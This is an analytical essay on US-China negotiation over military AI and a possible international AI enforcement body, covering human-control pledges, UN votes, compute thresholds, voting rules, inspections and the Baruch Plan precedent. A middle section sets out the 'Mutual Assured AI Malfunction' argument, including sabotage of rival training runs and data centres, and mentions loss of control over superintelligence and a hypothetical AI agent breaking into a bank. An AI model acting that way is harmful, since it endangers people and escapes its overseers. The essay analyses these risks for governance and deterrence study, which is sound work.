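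Purchasing records are better evidence of what the Chinese military wants. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that Chinese military units and state defence companies had published in 2020. The buyers wanted AI for uses including intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles, electronic warfare and maintenance. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies, and only 8% of all suppliers appeared on American export-control or sanctions lists. The records are several years old and leave out secret purchases, but they show how hard it is to tell Chinese military suppliers from ordinary technology companies. This difficulty helps explain why Washington keeps widening its controls.

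Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. American forces want speed for the same reason. If one side lets its machines respond in seconds, the several minutes an officer on the other side takes to check a target may look like a weakness.

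### The promises of human control

Biden and Xi made the first promise in November 2024, when they agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. It covers only the final decision, not the systems that inform it. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly detected incoming missiles would still have kept the promise. The two leaders also set up no way to check whether either country was keeping it.

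The second promise covers more military activity, but it is much less clear that both sides made it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

Bessent described the understanding in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version might require a ship's crew to approve each shot at an incoming missile, while the second could let a general approve an offensive and leave the choice of targets to machines. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, noted that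 the administration has not explained how much human involvement would be enough.

China's official account describes a proposal from Xi about AI in general, rather than the commitment about military operations that Bessent described. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary does not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz.

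Both accounts could be accurate, since the presidents may have discussed weapons and Beijing may have chosen not to mention it. But no written statement from the talks contains the understanding, so an American official who later accused China of breaking it would have no Chinese text to cite. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. For now, the understanding gives diplomats a starting point but commits the two militaries to very little.

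### Summits and votes

The United States and China have also avoided larger commitments in international meetings. Since 2023 a group of governments has held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce non-binding declarations. Both countries endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague, but only the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, according to Reuters.

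Votes at the UN show a similar American change. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives the 2023 result, and its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the three from December 2025.

| Resolution | For / against / abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee vote) | 164 / 5 / 8 | Did not oppose or abstain | Abstained |
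| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 / 6 / 7 | Against | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 167 / 5 / 5 | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| AI in nuclear command and control, 2025 | 118 / 9 / 44 | Against | Did not oppose |

The American government may have changed its position on autonomous weapons partly because the resolution's text changed. The 2023 version mainly asked for states' views and a report, while the 2025 version looked ahead to negotiations. But the government also opposed the resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange informal discussions.

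The United States joined Russia, Britain and France in voting against the General Assembly's demand for human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, despite its 2024 promise to Xi about human control of launch decisions. American officials could accept human control of a launch decision and still object to a UN demand that also covers the communications network. If so, the promise to Xi does not indicate whether Washington would accept the same principle as a general rule.

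China's record at the UN looks more cooperative, although it gives up little by abstaining. Separate talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. These countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In September 2026 the participants agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November they gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the outcome, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). As long as those two countries object, Chinese diplomats don't have to reveal what they would accept.

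### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

If agreements are this weak, fear of attack might restrain governments instead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The argument has five steps:

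1. A state that got far ahead in AI could gain a decisive military advantage. If it lost control of its systems instead, other countries would be in danger too.
2. Rivals would regard either outcome as a threat to their survival.
3. They could find out about such a project, through spying for example.
4. They could stop it, by hacking a training run, disrupting the power supply or, at the extreme, bombing the data centre.
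5. Each state, expecting this, would refrain from trying to dominate.

VOA reported that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. That supports the second half of the first step, at least as his opinion.

A simple formula helps to show where the argument could fail. Let *q* be the chance that the leader's project will give it dominance, *L* the rival's loss if that happens, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and *C* the cost the rival expects from retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival if

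*sqL* > *C*

Suppose *L* is 100, *s* is 50% and *C* is 20. A rival that estimates *q* at 20% expects to save 10 by attacking, which is less than *C*, so it holds back. If it estimates *q* at 60%, it expects to save 30, which is more than *C*, so it attacks.

The rival's estimate of *q* could easily be wrong, because progress in AI is hard to observe. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, and a better training method may leave no physical trace. Spies would learn more, but perhaps not in time. A rival might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The leader also cannot be sure which advances would provoke an attack, because nobody has defined the limit.

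Sabotage may also fail, which lowers *s*. Engineers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy or move it to another site, so an attack might gain the rival only a few months. In NSPM-11, Trump sought to make attacks harder still by ordering a plan for high-security computing facilities and telling agencies to help willing companies protect their data centres. This raises the security dilemma again, because any government would want to protect data centres from theft and hacking, but rivals that count on being able to sabotage American projects may see strong defences as preparation for dominance.

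The methods most likely to work are also the most dangerous. Hacking is easier to deny and less likely to start a war, but the victim may recover quickly. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas would do more lasting damage, but it would be an attack by one nuclear power on another's territory and might also cut off hospitals and banks that used the same computers. *C* would be enormous, and the threat would be hard to believe unless the rival thought the alternative was even worse.

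Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate some of these problems and recommend that governments make clear how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build large data centres far from cities and let others see more of what happens inside them. They could also reply that an uncertain threat can still deter. A government spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a project might hesitate if there were a one-in-three chance of losing it.

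But the comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. Jervis explains that nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither gains by striking first or has to respond to every increase in the other's arsenal. Sabotage of an AI project works only before the project succeeds, so a worried government has a reason to act early, when its information is poorest. The argument is more persuasive as a warning about what a frightened government might do than as a plan for keeping the peace.

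Its first step is also uncertain. American officials had a similar debate about the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a crash programme thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Opponents thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if it came second. Nobody yet knows which side's reasoning applies better to AI.

### Why governments will protect military work from checks

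The rules a government will accept also depend on how decisive it expects AI to be in war. Jervis argues that states can cooperate more easily when being cheated would do them little harm. If a lead of a few months in AI could settle a war, cheating by either the United States or China could leave the other facing defeat.

A government that expects AI to be that decisive would want very reliable checks on its rival but would also have the most reason to refuse them itself. Inspectors might reveal how good its military systems were, where they were weak and which buildings an enemy should attack first. The openness that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend would reassure a rival about a harmless project but help it plan an attack on a dangerous one.

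Governments could avoid disputes over military AI by exempting military work, as the UN did for its scientific panel and Global Dialogue. The United States and China would both find an agreement with this exemption easier to sign. But a state could then move a prohibited training run to an army data centre, or declare a commercial data centre to be military, and inspectors would have no right to enter. Since a hospital and an air force can use the same model, the exemption could cover almost any system a government wanted to hide.

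## Disagreement over an enforcement body's mandate, limits and votes

Before an enforcement body could start work, governments would have to agree on which dangers it covers, which activities it restricts, how strict each limit is, how members vote and whether military projects are exempt. American and Chinese officials have reasons to disagree about all of these, because they sometimes fear different things and because the same rule can burden one country more than the other.

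### Which dangers count

On 14 May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first formal talks on AI. Technology and national security officials led the American delegation, while diplomats who handle relations with North America led the Chinese one, with support from technology agencies. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including chip controls. The two governments issued separate accounts of the meeting and no joint statement.

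China resisted American efforts to discuss AI risks apart from export controls, according to *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a Project Syndicate commentary on the talks. Many Chinese experts thought the risks were distant and suspected Washington of using them to keep China in second place, while the chip controls were already hurting Chinese companies. The commentary cites no Chinese source for these suspicions, but they fit what the Chinese side said in public.

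China would probably want an enforcement body's mandate to cover unequal access to chips and models. In a declaration issued in Shanghai in 2024, its foreign ministry asserted every country's right to "independent development". A body with that mandate might rule on American export controls, which Washington would be very reluctant to allow. Many poorer countries would probably side with China, because they want access too.

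**Terrorist misuse** is the easiest danger to agree on, since neither government gains if a criminal group uses AI to design a pathogen. In May 2026 US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The two governments may still disagree about the remedy. American officials could defend a ban on publishing the strongest open-weight models as counterterrorism, while Chinese officials could see it as an attack on their influence abroad.

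**Loss of control** threatens both countries too, but they may disagree about how likely it is and how much growth to give up to prevent it. Experts are also divided. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Trump told Fox News in May 2026 that he wanted "some guardrails", but that it was hard for competitors to agree on them.

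Political content and surveillance are the least suitable subjects for a common mandate. Given China's content rules, its negotiators could call a foreign chatbot a security risk if it criticises the Communist Party. The American government would struggle to accept international rules on content even if it wanted them, because recent Supreme Court decisions suggest that the Constitution may protect code as speech, as Project Syndicate explains.

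Objections over surveillance would come mainly from Beijing. Geopolitechs interprets the American complaint in Geneva about AI misuse as a reference to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Chinese leaders would be unlikely to let foreigners judge how Chinese police use AI. Washington might not welcome the scrutiny either, since the US government also conducts extensive surveillance. The easiest bargain would be to leave both subjects out of the body's mandate, but then it could do nothing for people whose own governments use AI against them.

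### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"

The two governments use different names for the technology. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on "AI" and said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

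Trump uses the new term, "super intelligence", for AI in general, so diplomats can easily translate between the two texts. The term would cause more trouble in a treaty. A ban on developing "super intelligence" would cover an ordinary chatbot in Trump's sense, but it might not cover any existing system in the sense researchers use. A company accused of breaking the ban could choose the meaning that suited it.

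Scher and colleagues avoid this problem in their draft agreement. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition. But they also treat any unauthorised training above the agreement's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would only have to show how much computing a developer had used, not what the finished model could do.

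The White House also announced a communication channel for "SI incidents", but Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents qualify and what notifications they require. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might expect an official warning, while Washington might treat the break-in as an ordinary crime.

### Which activities to restrict

An enforcement body could restrict the training, release or use of AI models, or the research behind them. As in the earlier payoff example, the United States might prefer to limit release, while China might prefer to limit training. Neither would want to restrict use much, because both want AI in their hospitals and factories.

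If the two governments wait too long to limit AI training, they may also have to negotiate limits on use, which both would find more burdensome. Scher and colleagues argue that once a developer has trained a model capable of causing a catastrophe, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously require this, but developers have released stronger models since.

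A limit on research would probably burden China more than a limit on computing power would. A country with fewer chips has more to gain from methods that need fewer of them, and Scher and colleagues would restrict such methods. Their draft would still allow work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, which suits China's AI Plus plan. A general-purpose model that controls factory robots might be hard to classify, because the same advance could improve both the robots and AI in general.

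### Three designs

**The Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft**, which Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025, is the strictest of the three designs considered here. States would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the computing it would use. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then each have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, but any further training of those models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

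An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that tracks chips and applies the limits. The draft would settle part of the chip dispute in China's favour, since members could normally sell each other AI chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's unanimous approval. The United States could therefore block sales of this equipment to China, but China could also block the sale of a Dutch machine to a factory in Arizona.

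Taiwan's membership is a difficult question because Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement without formally joining. It has done the same with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and allows international inspections of its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

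**A body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)** would let countries keep their data centres if inspectors could confirm that the centres were used only for permitted purposes. The IAEA, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, negotiates the details of inspections with each country. An AI body could do the same to adapt its checks to different data centres. The IAEA also promotes peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI body could help poorer countries obtain computing power, as China wants.

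The difficulty is that the NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and requires only its other members to accept inspections. An AI treaty that exempted both countries from inspections might suit them, but it would do little to reassure either about the other. If the treaty set the threshold for exemption so high that only the United States met it, China would almost certainly refuse to join. A useful AI treaty would have to subject the leading powers to inspections at least as strict as everyone else's.

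**Certification of national jurisdictions** would leave more of the oversight to each country's regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states whose oversight of AI meets international standards, rather than individual companies or projects. Member states could enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. The design follows the approach of the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping, according to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*.

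The United States and China might both like to keep their own regulators in charge. Trager and colleagues want to extend a system of standards, licensing and liability to the whole world, and the United States could fail a test based on that system because Trump has declined to license frontier models. China already has binding rules and might pass more easily on paper, even though it wrote many of them to control political content.

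If the organisation refused to certify the United States or China, other members would have to stop importing many of that country's goods. As more factories adopt AI, the ban would grow to cover most of their trade with one of the world's largest economies. Few members could afford that, so they would probably press the organisation to certify both countries regardless of what it found.

| | Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Body modelled on the IAEA | Certification of jurisdictions |
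|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Loss of control | Prohibited use of permitted facilities | Weak national oversight |
| Main limit | Fixed amounts of training compute | Terms of the treaty and inspection agreements | Common standards for national rules |
| Military work | Covered, with special arrangements for sensitive sites | Depends on the privileges of leading states | Outside the scheme |
| Likely American objection | The United States could not extend its lead | Other members might outvote it | It might have to license new models |
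| Likely Chinese objection | American companies could keep their stronger existing models | China might not qualify for the privileged class | Washington and its allies could use import bans as trade sanctions |

### Who would be exempt

Many governments already exempt military work from their AI laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions across the jurisdictions it studied. States often use unpublished rules in these areas, so when outsiders find no rule, they cannot tell whether one exists.

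Scher and colleagues instead propose limits that apply to everyone, but with different checks at sensitive sites. For instance, foreign inspectors might have less physical access to a military data centre and rely more on automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that other members may think this unfair. The United States and China would also have to agree on which sites were sensitive, and each would have a reason to classify the sites holding its most valuable computers as sensitive.

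Exemptions for civilian work could cause disputes too. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could allow larger training runs for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China objected. China might request an exemption for a model that runs warehouse robots, and American officials might object that an army could use the same model to move ammunition.

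### Whom a compute threshold would restrain

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by current standards. According to the figures Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴. OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model. Neither company could lawfully repeat this training under the draft. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

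At 40% of its theoretical speed, the American supercomputer Colossus would reach the limit in about three and a half hours. A Chinese company would take about 39 days if it rented the most computing power that Washington's November 2026 rule allows at one site without a licence. Both could exceed the limit, but the United States would give up more by accepting it, because American companies have the computers to train models using hundreds of times more computation than it allows.

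Chinese officials could still say that the draft left their country in second place, because American companies could keep using the strong models they had already trained. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead but could keep much of it.

That remaining lead might shrink through distillation, which the compute limits would barely restrict. Training a model usually takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Suppose a Chinese company took an older model that used 100 billion parameters per token and trained it further on 16 billion tokens of answers from an American model. This would take just under 10²² FLOP, so the company would not even have to report it.

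Better algorithms would weaken the limit further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, a run of *C* FLOP *t* years from now would achieve as much as a run of *C* × 3ᵗ FLOP today. The table shows the effect.

| Years after the agreement | FLOP needed today to match a future run at the 10²⁴ limit | Limit that would keep the original strictness |
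|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 6 | 7 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

After one year, a developer could lawfully match DeepSeek-V3, and after six years, a model that would take 100 days to train on Colossus today. To prevent this, the technical body would have to lower the limit almost to today's reporting level within about four years. It would also have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The draft requires monitoring above a capacity equal to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the body lowered that threshold at the same rate, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years.

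Progress may not always be so steady. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about a sevenfold gain on its own, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The draft restricts research to slow such advances, but inspectors would find a few people working on a better algorithm harder to detect than a large data centre.

China would probably gain more than the United States if the limit on training runs stayed fixed while algorithms improved. American companies could no longer use their larger computers for bigger training runs, so success would depend more on ideas. The two countries seem closer in ideas than in computing power, judging by how many notable models each produces. Washington would then have more reason than Beijing to lower the limit or restrict research. Their positions could reverse if American researchers used their extra chips to run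 many small experiments and found better methods first.

### Veto, majority or technical staff

If a compute limit needs regular revision, the power to change it may matter more than its initial level. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China a mutual veto, so either could block a decision by the Executive Council or overturn one by the technical body. The Council alone would adopt amendments, and members outside it could only make recommendations.

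A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and offer an explanation within five days. If that doesn't settle the dispute, the complaining government can take it to the Council, which can declare a violation, order extra monitoring, require the accused state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Under the same rule, the United States and China could each veto a ruling against itself, but Brazil could not.

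A mutual veto reassures both powers that the body will not act against them, but it leaves each with little protection from the other. The draft also lets any member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, with cyberattacks or military force as a last resort. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any criticism of it. Either power could therefore block attempts to restrain it, whether it had broken the training limit or attacked another country for supposedly doing so.

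A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions go beyond most precedents. The United States would lose the most by leaving, because it has the most chips. But it might ignore the conditions, and the other members would then have to accept this or confront a nuclear power.

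**Majority voting** would stop any one country from blocking decisions, but the results would depend on how the body allocated votes. If each state had one vote, the United States could expect to lose heavily again, as it did in the UN General Assembly's votes on military AI in December 2025. China was less isolated in those votes.

Members could instead weight votes by computing power, which would give the United States 75% of the vote, China 15% and everyone else 10%, based on the UN panel's estimate. The United States could then pass any measure that needed a two-thirds majority without allies. China could block a measure by itself only if the rules required more than 85% of the vote. Each power would probably reject the formula that favoured the other.

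**Delegating to technical staff** would speed up decisions. Under the draft, the technical body's director-general could change a compute threshold at once if delay created a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If a new algorithm helped one country's companies most, that country's government could bring back the old limit after 30 days by withholding approval.

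Governments could reverse this default, so that an emergency limit stayed in force until both powers agreed to lift it. The staff would then have real power, and the two governments would probably fight harder over who led them. Both must approve the director-general, who serves a four-year term, so either could leave the post empty. Technical knowledge also cannot settle every question. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but governments have to decide how much risk to accept in return for faster growth.

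### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed an international body whose penalties no great power could veto. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to a UN commission on 14 June. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license the rest. Only the authority would have the right to research atomic explosives.

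Baruch wanted swift penalties for violations such as building a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He warned that a state might produce a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Long debates in the UN Security Council, where each of the five great powers had a veto, would take too much of that time. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The proposal had a warm public reception, but several delegates privately called its veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

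The Soviet Union could expect to lose many votes in a UN where the United States had more allies, and it would not give up its veto. It also wanted the weapons banned before a control system was set up, whereas under Baruch's plan the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working. The Soviet government kept to this position in later talks. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that its 1948 instructions to its delegation rejected production quotas without a prior ban.

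The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check for a Soviet programme. Baruch proposed to introduce controls in stages, but this did not settle who would take the first serious risk. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Both countries continued their weapons programmes.

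A better voting rule might not have saved the plan. According to the University of Maryland's summary of the Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. A government that has decided to build its own weapon can use objections to a clause as an excuse to refuse, even if those objections are valid.

The American offer to give up the veto also suited American interests in 1946. Washington could expect most UN members to support it, so it risked less than Moscow did. It has much less reason to make the same offer for AI after its recent defeats in the General Assembly.

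China is closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons in 1946, but the two governments could still disagree over who should make the first concession. The United States would want inspections in China to begin before it relaxed its chip controls, while China would want the controls relaxed first.

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives members 120 days to bring their larger groups of AI chips into declared facilities, but does not delay the ban on large training runs. Each side might therefore have to stop training up to four months before inspectors could confirm that the other had stopped. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are, which would reduce the risk of secret training, but they could still miss smaller ones.

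## Inspections, findings and penalties when the two powers disagree

Suppose the United States and China have signed the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A Chinese military medical institute near Hohhot runs a data centre with the computing power of 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. China has declared the site and says the chips run existing models for army hospitals. Because the site is military, inspectors rely on meters instead of entering the machine halls.

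One month, the power readings stay high day and night, as they would during training. An engineer tells American intelligence that the institute is building a new general-purpose model. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, the chips would pass the limit in about 15 days and reach 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60. Beijing replies that the model designs treatments for victims of biological attack, and that the exemption for medical technology covers it.

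The case is hypothetical, but it follows the procedure in the draft. Washington could block the same steps as Beijing if an American laboratory had trained the model.

| Step | Procedure in the draft | Who could stop it | Likely ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A member raises its concern; the accused state has five days to explain | The United States, by keeping quiet | Protecting its source, or the agreement |
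| Access | The Executive Council approves a challenge inspection by consensus | China | The site is military and the work exempt |
| Inspection | A team that both governments accept enters within 24 hours | China, by rejecting inspectors or closing rooms | Military and commercial secrets |
| Finding | The Council decides whether China broke the agreement | China | The purpose was medical |
| Vote on a penalty | The Council orders measures or calls for sanctions | China | There was no violation, or the penalty is excessive |
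| Penalty | Members carry it out | Any member with trade to lose | Cost, or doubts about legality |

### The alarm

Washington would have to reveal some of what it knows to accuse China, and Chinese security officers would then start looking for the engineer. The engineer could instead use the technical body's confidential channel for whistleblowers. But the draft also requires the technical body to give both governments all the information it receives that is relevant to compliance. Even without a name, a report could identify its author if it contained details that only a dozen people knew.

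Washington might also keep quiet to protect the agreement. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute sceptical of arms control, argues that American officials are usually reluctant to act on violations because they want to keep the process going. They did the opposite with Iraq. According to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that it was still pursuing them. The agencies had earlier missed much of what Iraq was hiding, which came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

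A powerful state can also get rid of the investigators who report violations. From 2009 a UN panel of experts investigated violations of the sanctions on North Korea. By early 2024 it was examining reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, which 13 members of the Security Council had supported. China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, although the sanctions remained. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October, but it lacked the UN's authority to request information from Russia and China.

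An AI body could avoid this by giving its monitors a permanent mandate. The draft gives them one, but the United States and China must agree on the technical body's budget, so either could block its funding.

### Access to the site

Beijing could veto a challenge inspection of its own institute, because the draft requires consensus between the two powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so an accused state would need 31 votes to block it. This rule is much stronger, but by 2025 no government had used it in the convention's 28 years. A government that demanded an inspection and found nothing would look foolish, and could expect a demand for an inspection in return.

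A veto would at least look suspicious. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that nuclear inspectors can presume a state that refuses to cooperate has something to hide. An agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation.

The Iraqi case shows the risk of presuming that a state that blocks inspectors is hiding a violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission called UNSCOM had to confirm that Iraq had disarmed. Coe and Vaynman report that most of Iraq's obstruction involved visits to presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. The inspectors had good reason to go there, since the palaces were big enough to hide weapons work and the office was responsible for concealing it. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

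UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return until November 2002. The United States invaded four months later and did not find the weapons it had alleged. Treating a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach of procedure, with its own modest penalty, would be safer than treating it as proof of a secret programme.

A nuclear power can also withdraw access it has already granted. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*), and the United States could not make it resume.

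### What inspectors reveal

Saddam had good reason to fear the inspectors, because the CIA placed its own people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Coe and Vaynman treat this as an example of the general problem that inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but may also show a rival where that state is weak.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly arm while another watches. More inspection makes cheating easier to catch but may also improve the watching state's chances in a conflict. They prove that without this military side effect, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With the side effect, there may be no level that both states can accept.

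A simplified version shows how this can happen. Let *t* be the chance that inspectors would catch a secret training run, *G* China's gain if they miss it, and *P* its loss if they catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if

*t* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *P*)

Now let *D* be what the agreement is worth to the United States, and *E* × *t* what it could gain by breaking the agreement and exploiting what the inspectors had learned. It keeps the agreement if

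*t* ≤ *D* / *E*

If *G* is 60 and *P* is 40, inspectors need at least a 60% chance of catching a secret run. If *D* is 30 and *E* is 40, China is safe as long as that chance is no more than 75%, so any chance from 60% to 75% meets both conditions. But if inspectors would see more valuable secrets and *E* rises to 60, the safe maximum falls to 50% and no chance meets both. Raising the penalty *P* to 90 would fix this, because a 40% chance of detection would then be enough. A body with strong penalties can therefore use less intrusive inspections.

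Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that the Iraq War would not have happened without this trade-off. That is doubtful, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials might have wanted an invasion even if inspectors had cleared Iraq completely.

The history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is more encouraging. The United States first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. The two sides later settled on narrower inspections. American experts designed a sensor for a factory gate that could tell whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

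The great powers faced a similar problem between the world wars. They limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, but failed to limit air forces, because an aircraft factory could switch from civilian to military production and only inspectors could have checked whether it had. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

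A large data centre is hard to hide, but it is also hard to tell from outside what its chips are computing. At the Hohhot institute, American inspectors might learn how well Chinese chips perform, how the army prepares for biological attack and which building to bomb, so China would have reason to keep them out even if its medical explanation were true.

A neutral inspectorate could help if it told governments only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep out spies, and UNSCOM's history makes that trust difficult. Under the draft, by contrast, the technical body may not withhold any inspection results from Washington or Beijing, although inspectors are supposed to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. This suits two governments that want to judge for themselves, but it gives China less protection.

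### What technical checks could show

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal check would show that a state is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) argues that new tools could do this for AI. Most of these tools still need development.

In a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues write that inspectors must confirm both that a state is using chips as it declared and that there are no large undeclared uses. They describe six ways of gathering evidence, and the table shows how these apply to the institute.

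| Method | How it would work at the institute | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they compute | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips might need replacing |
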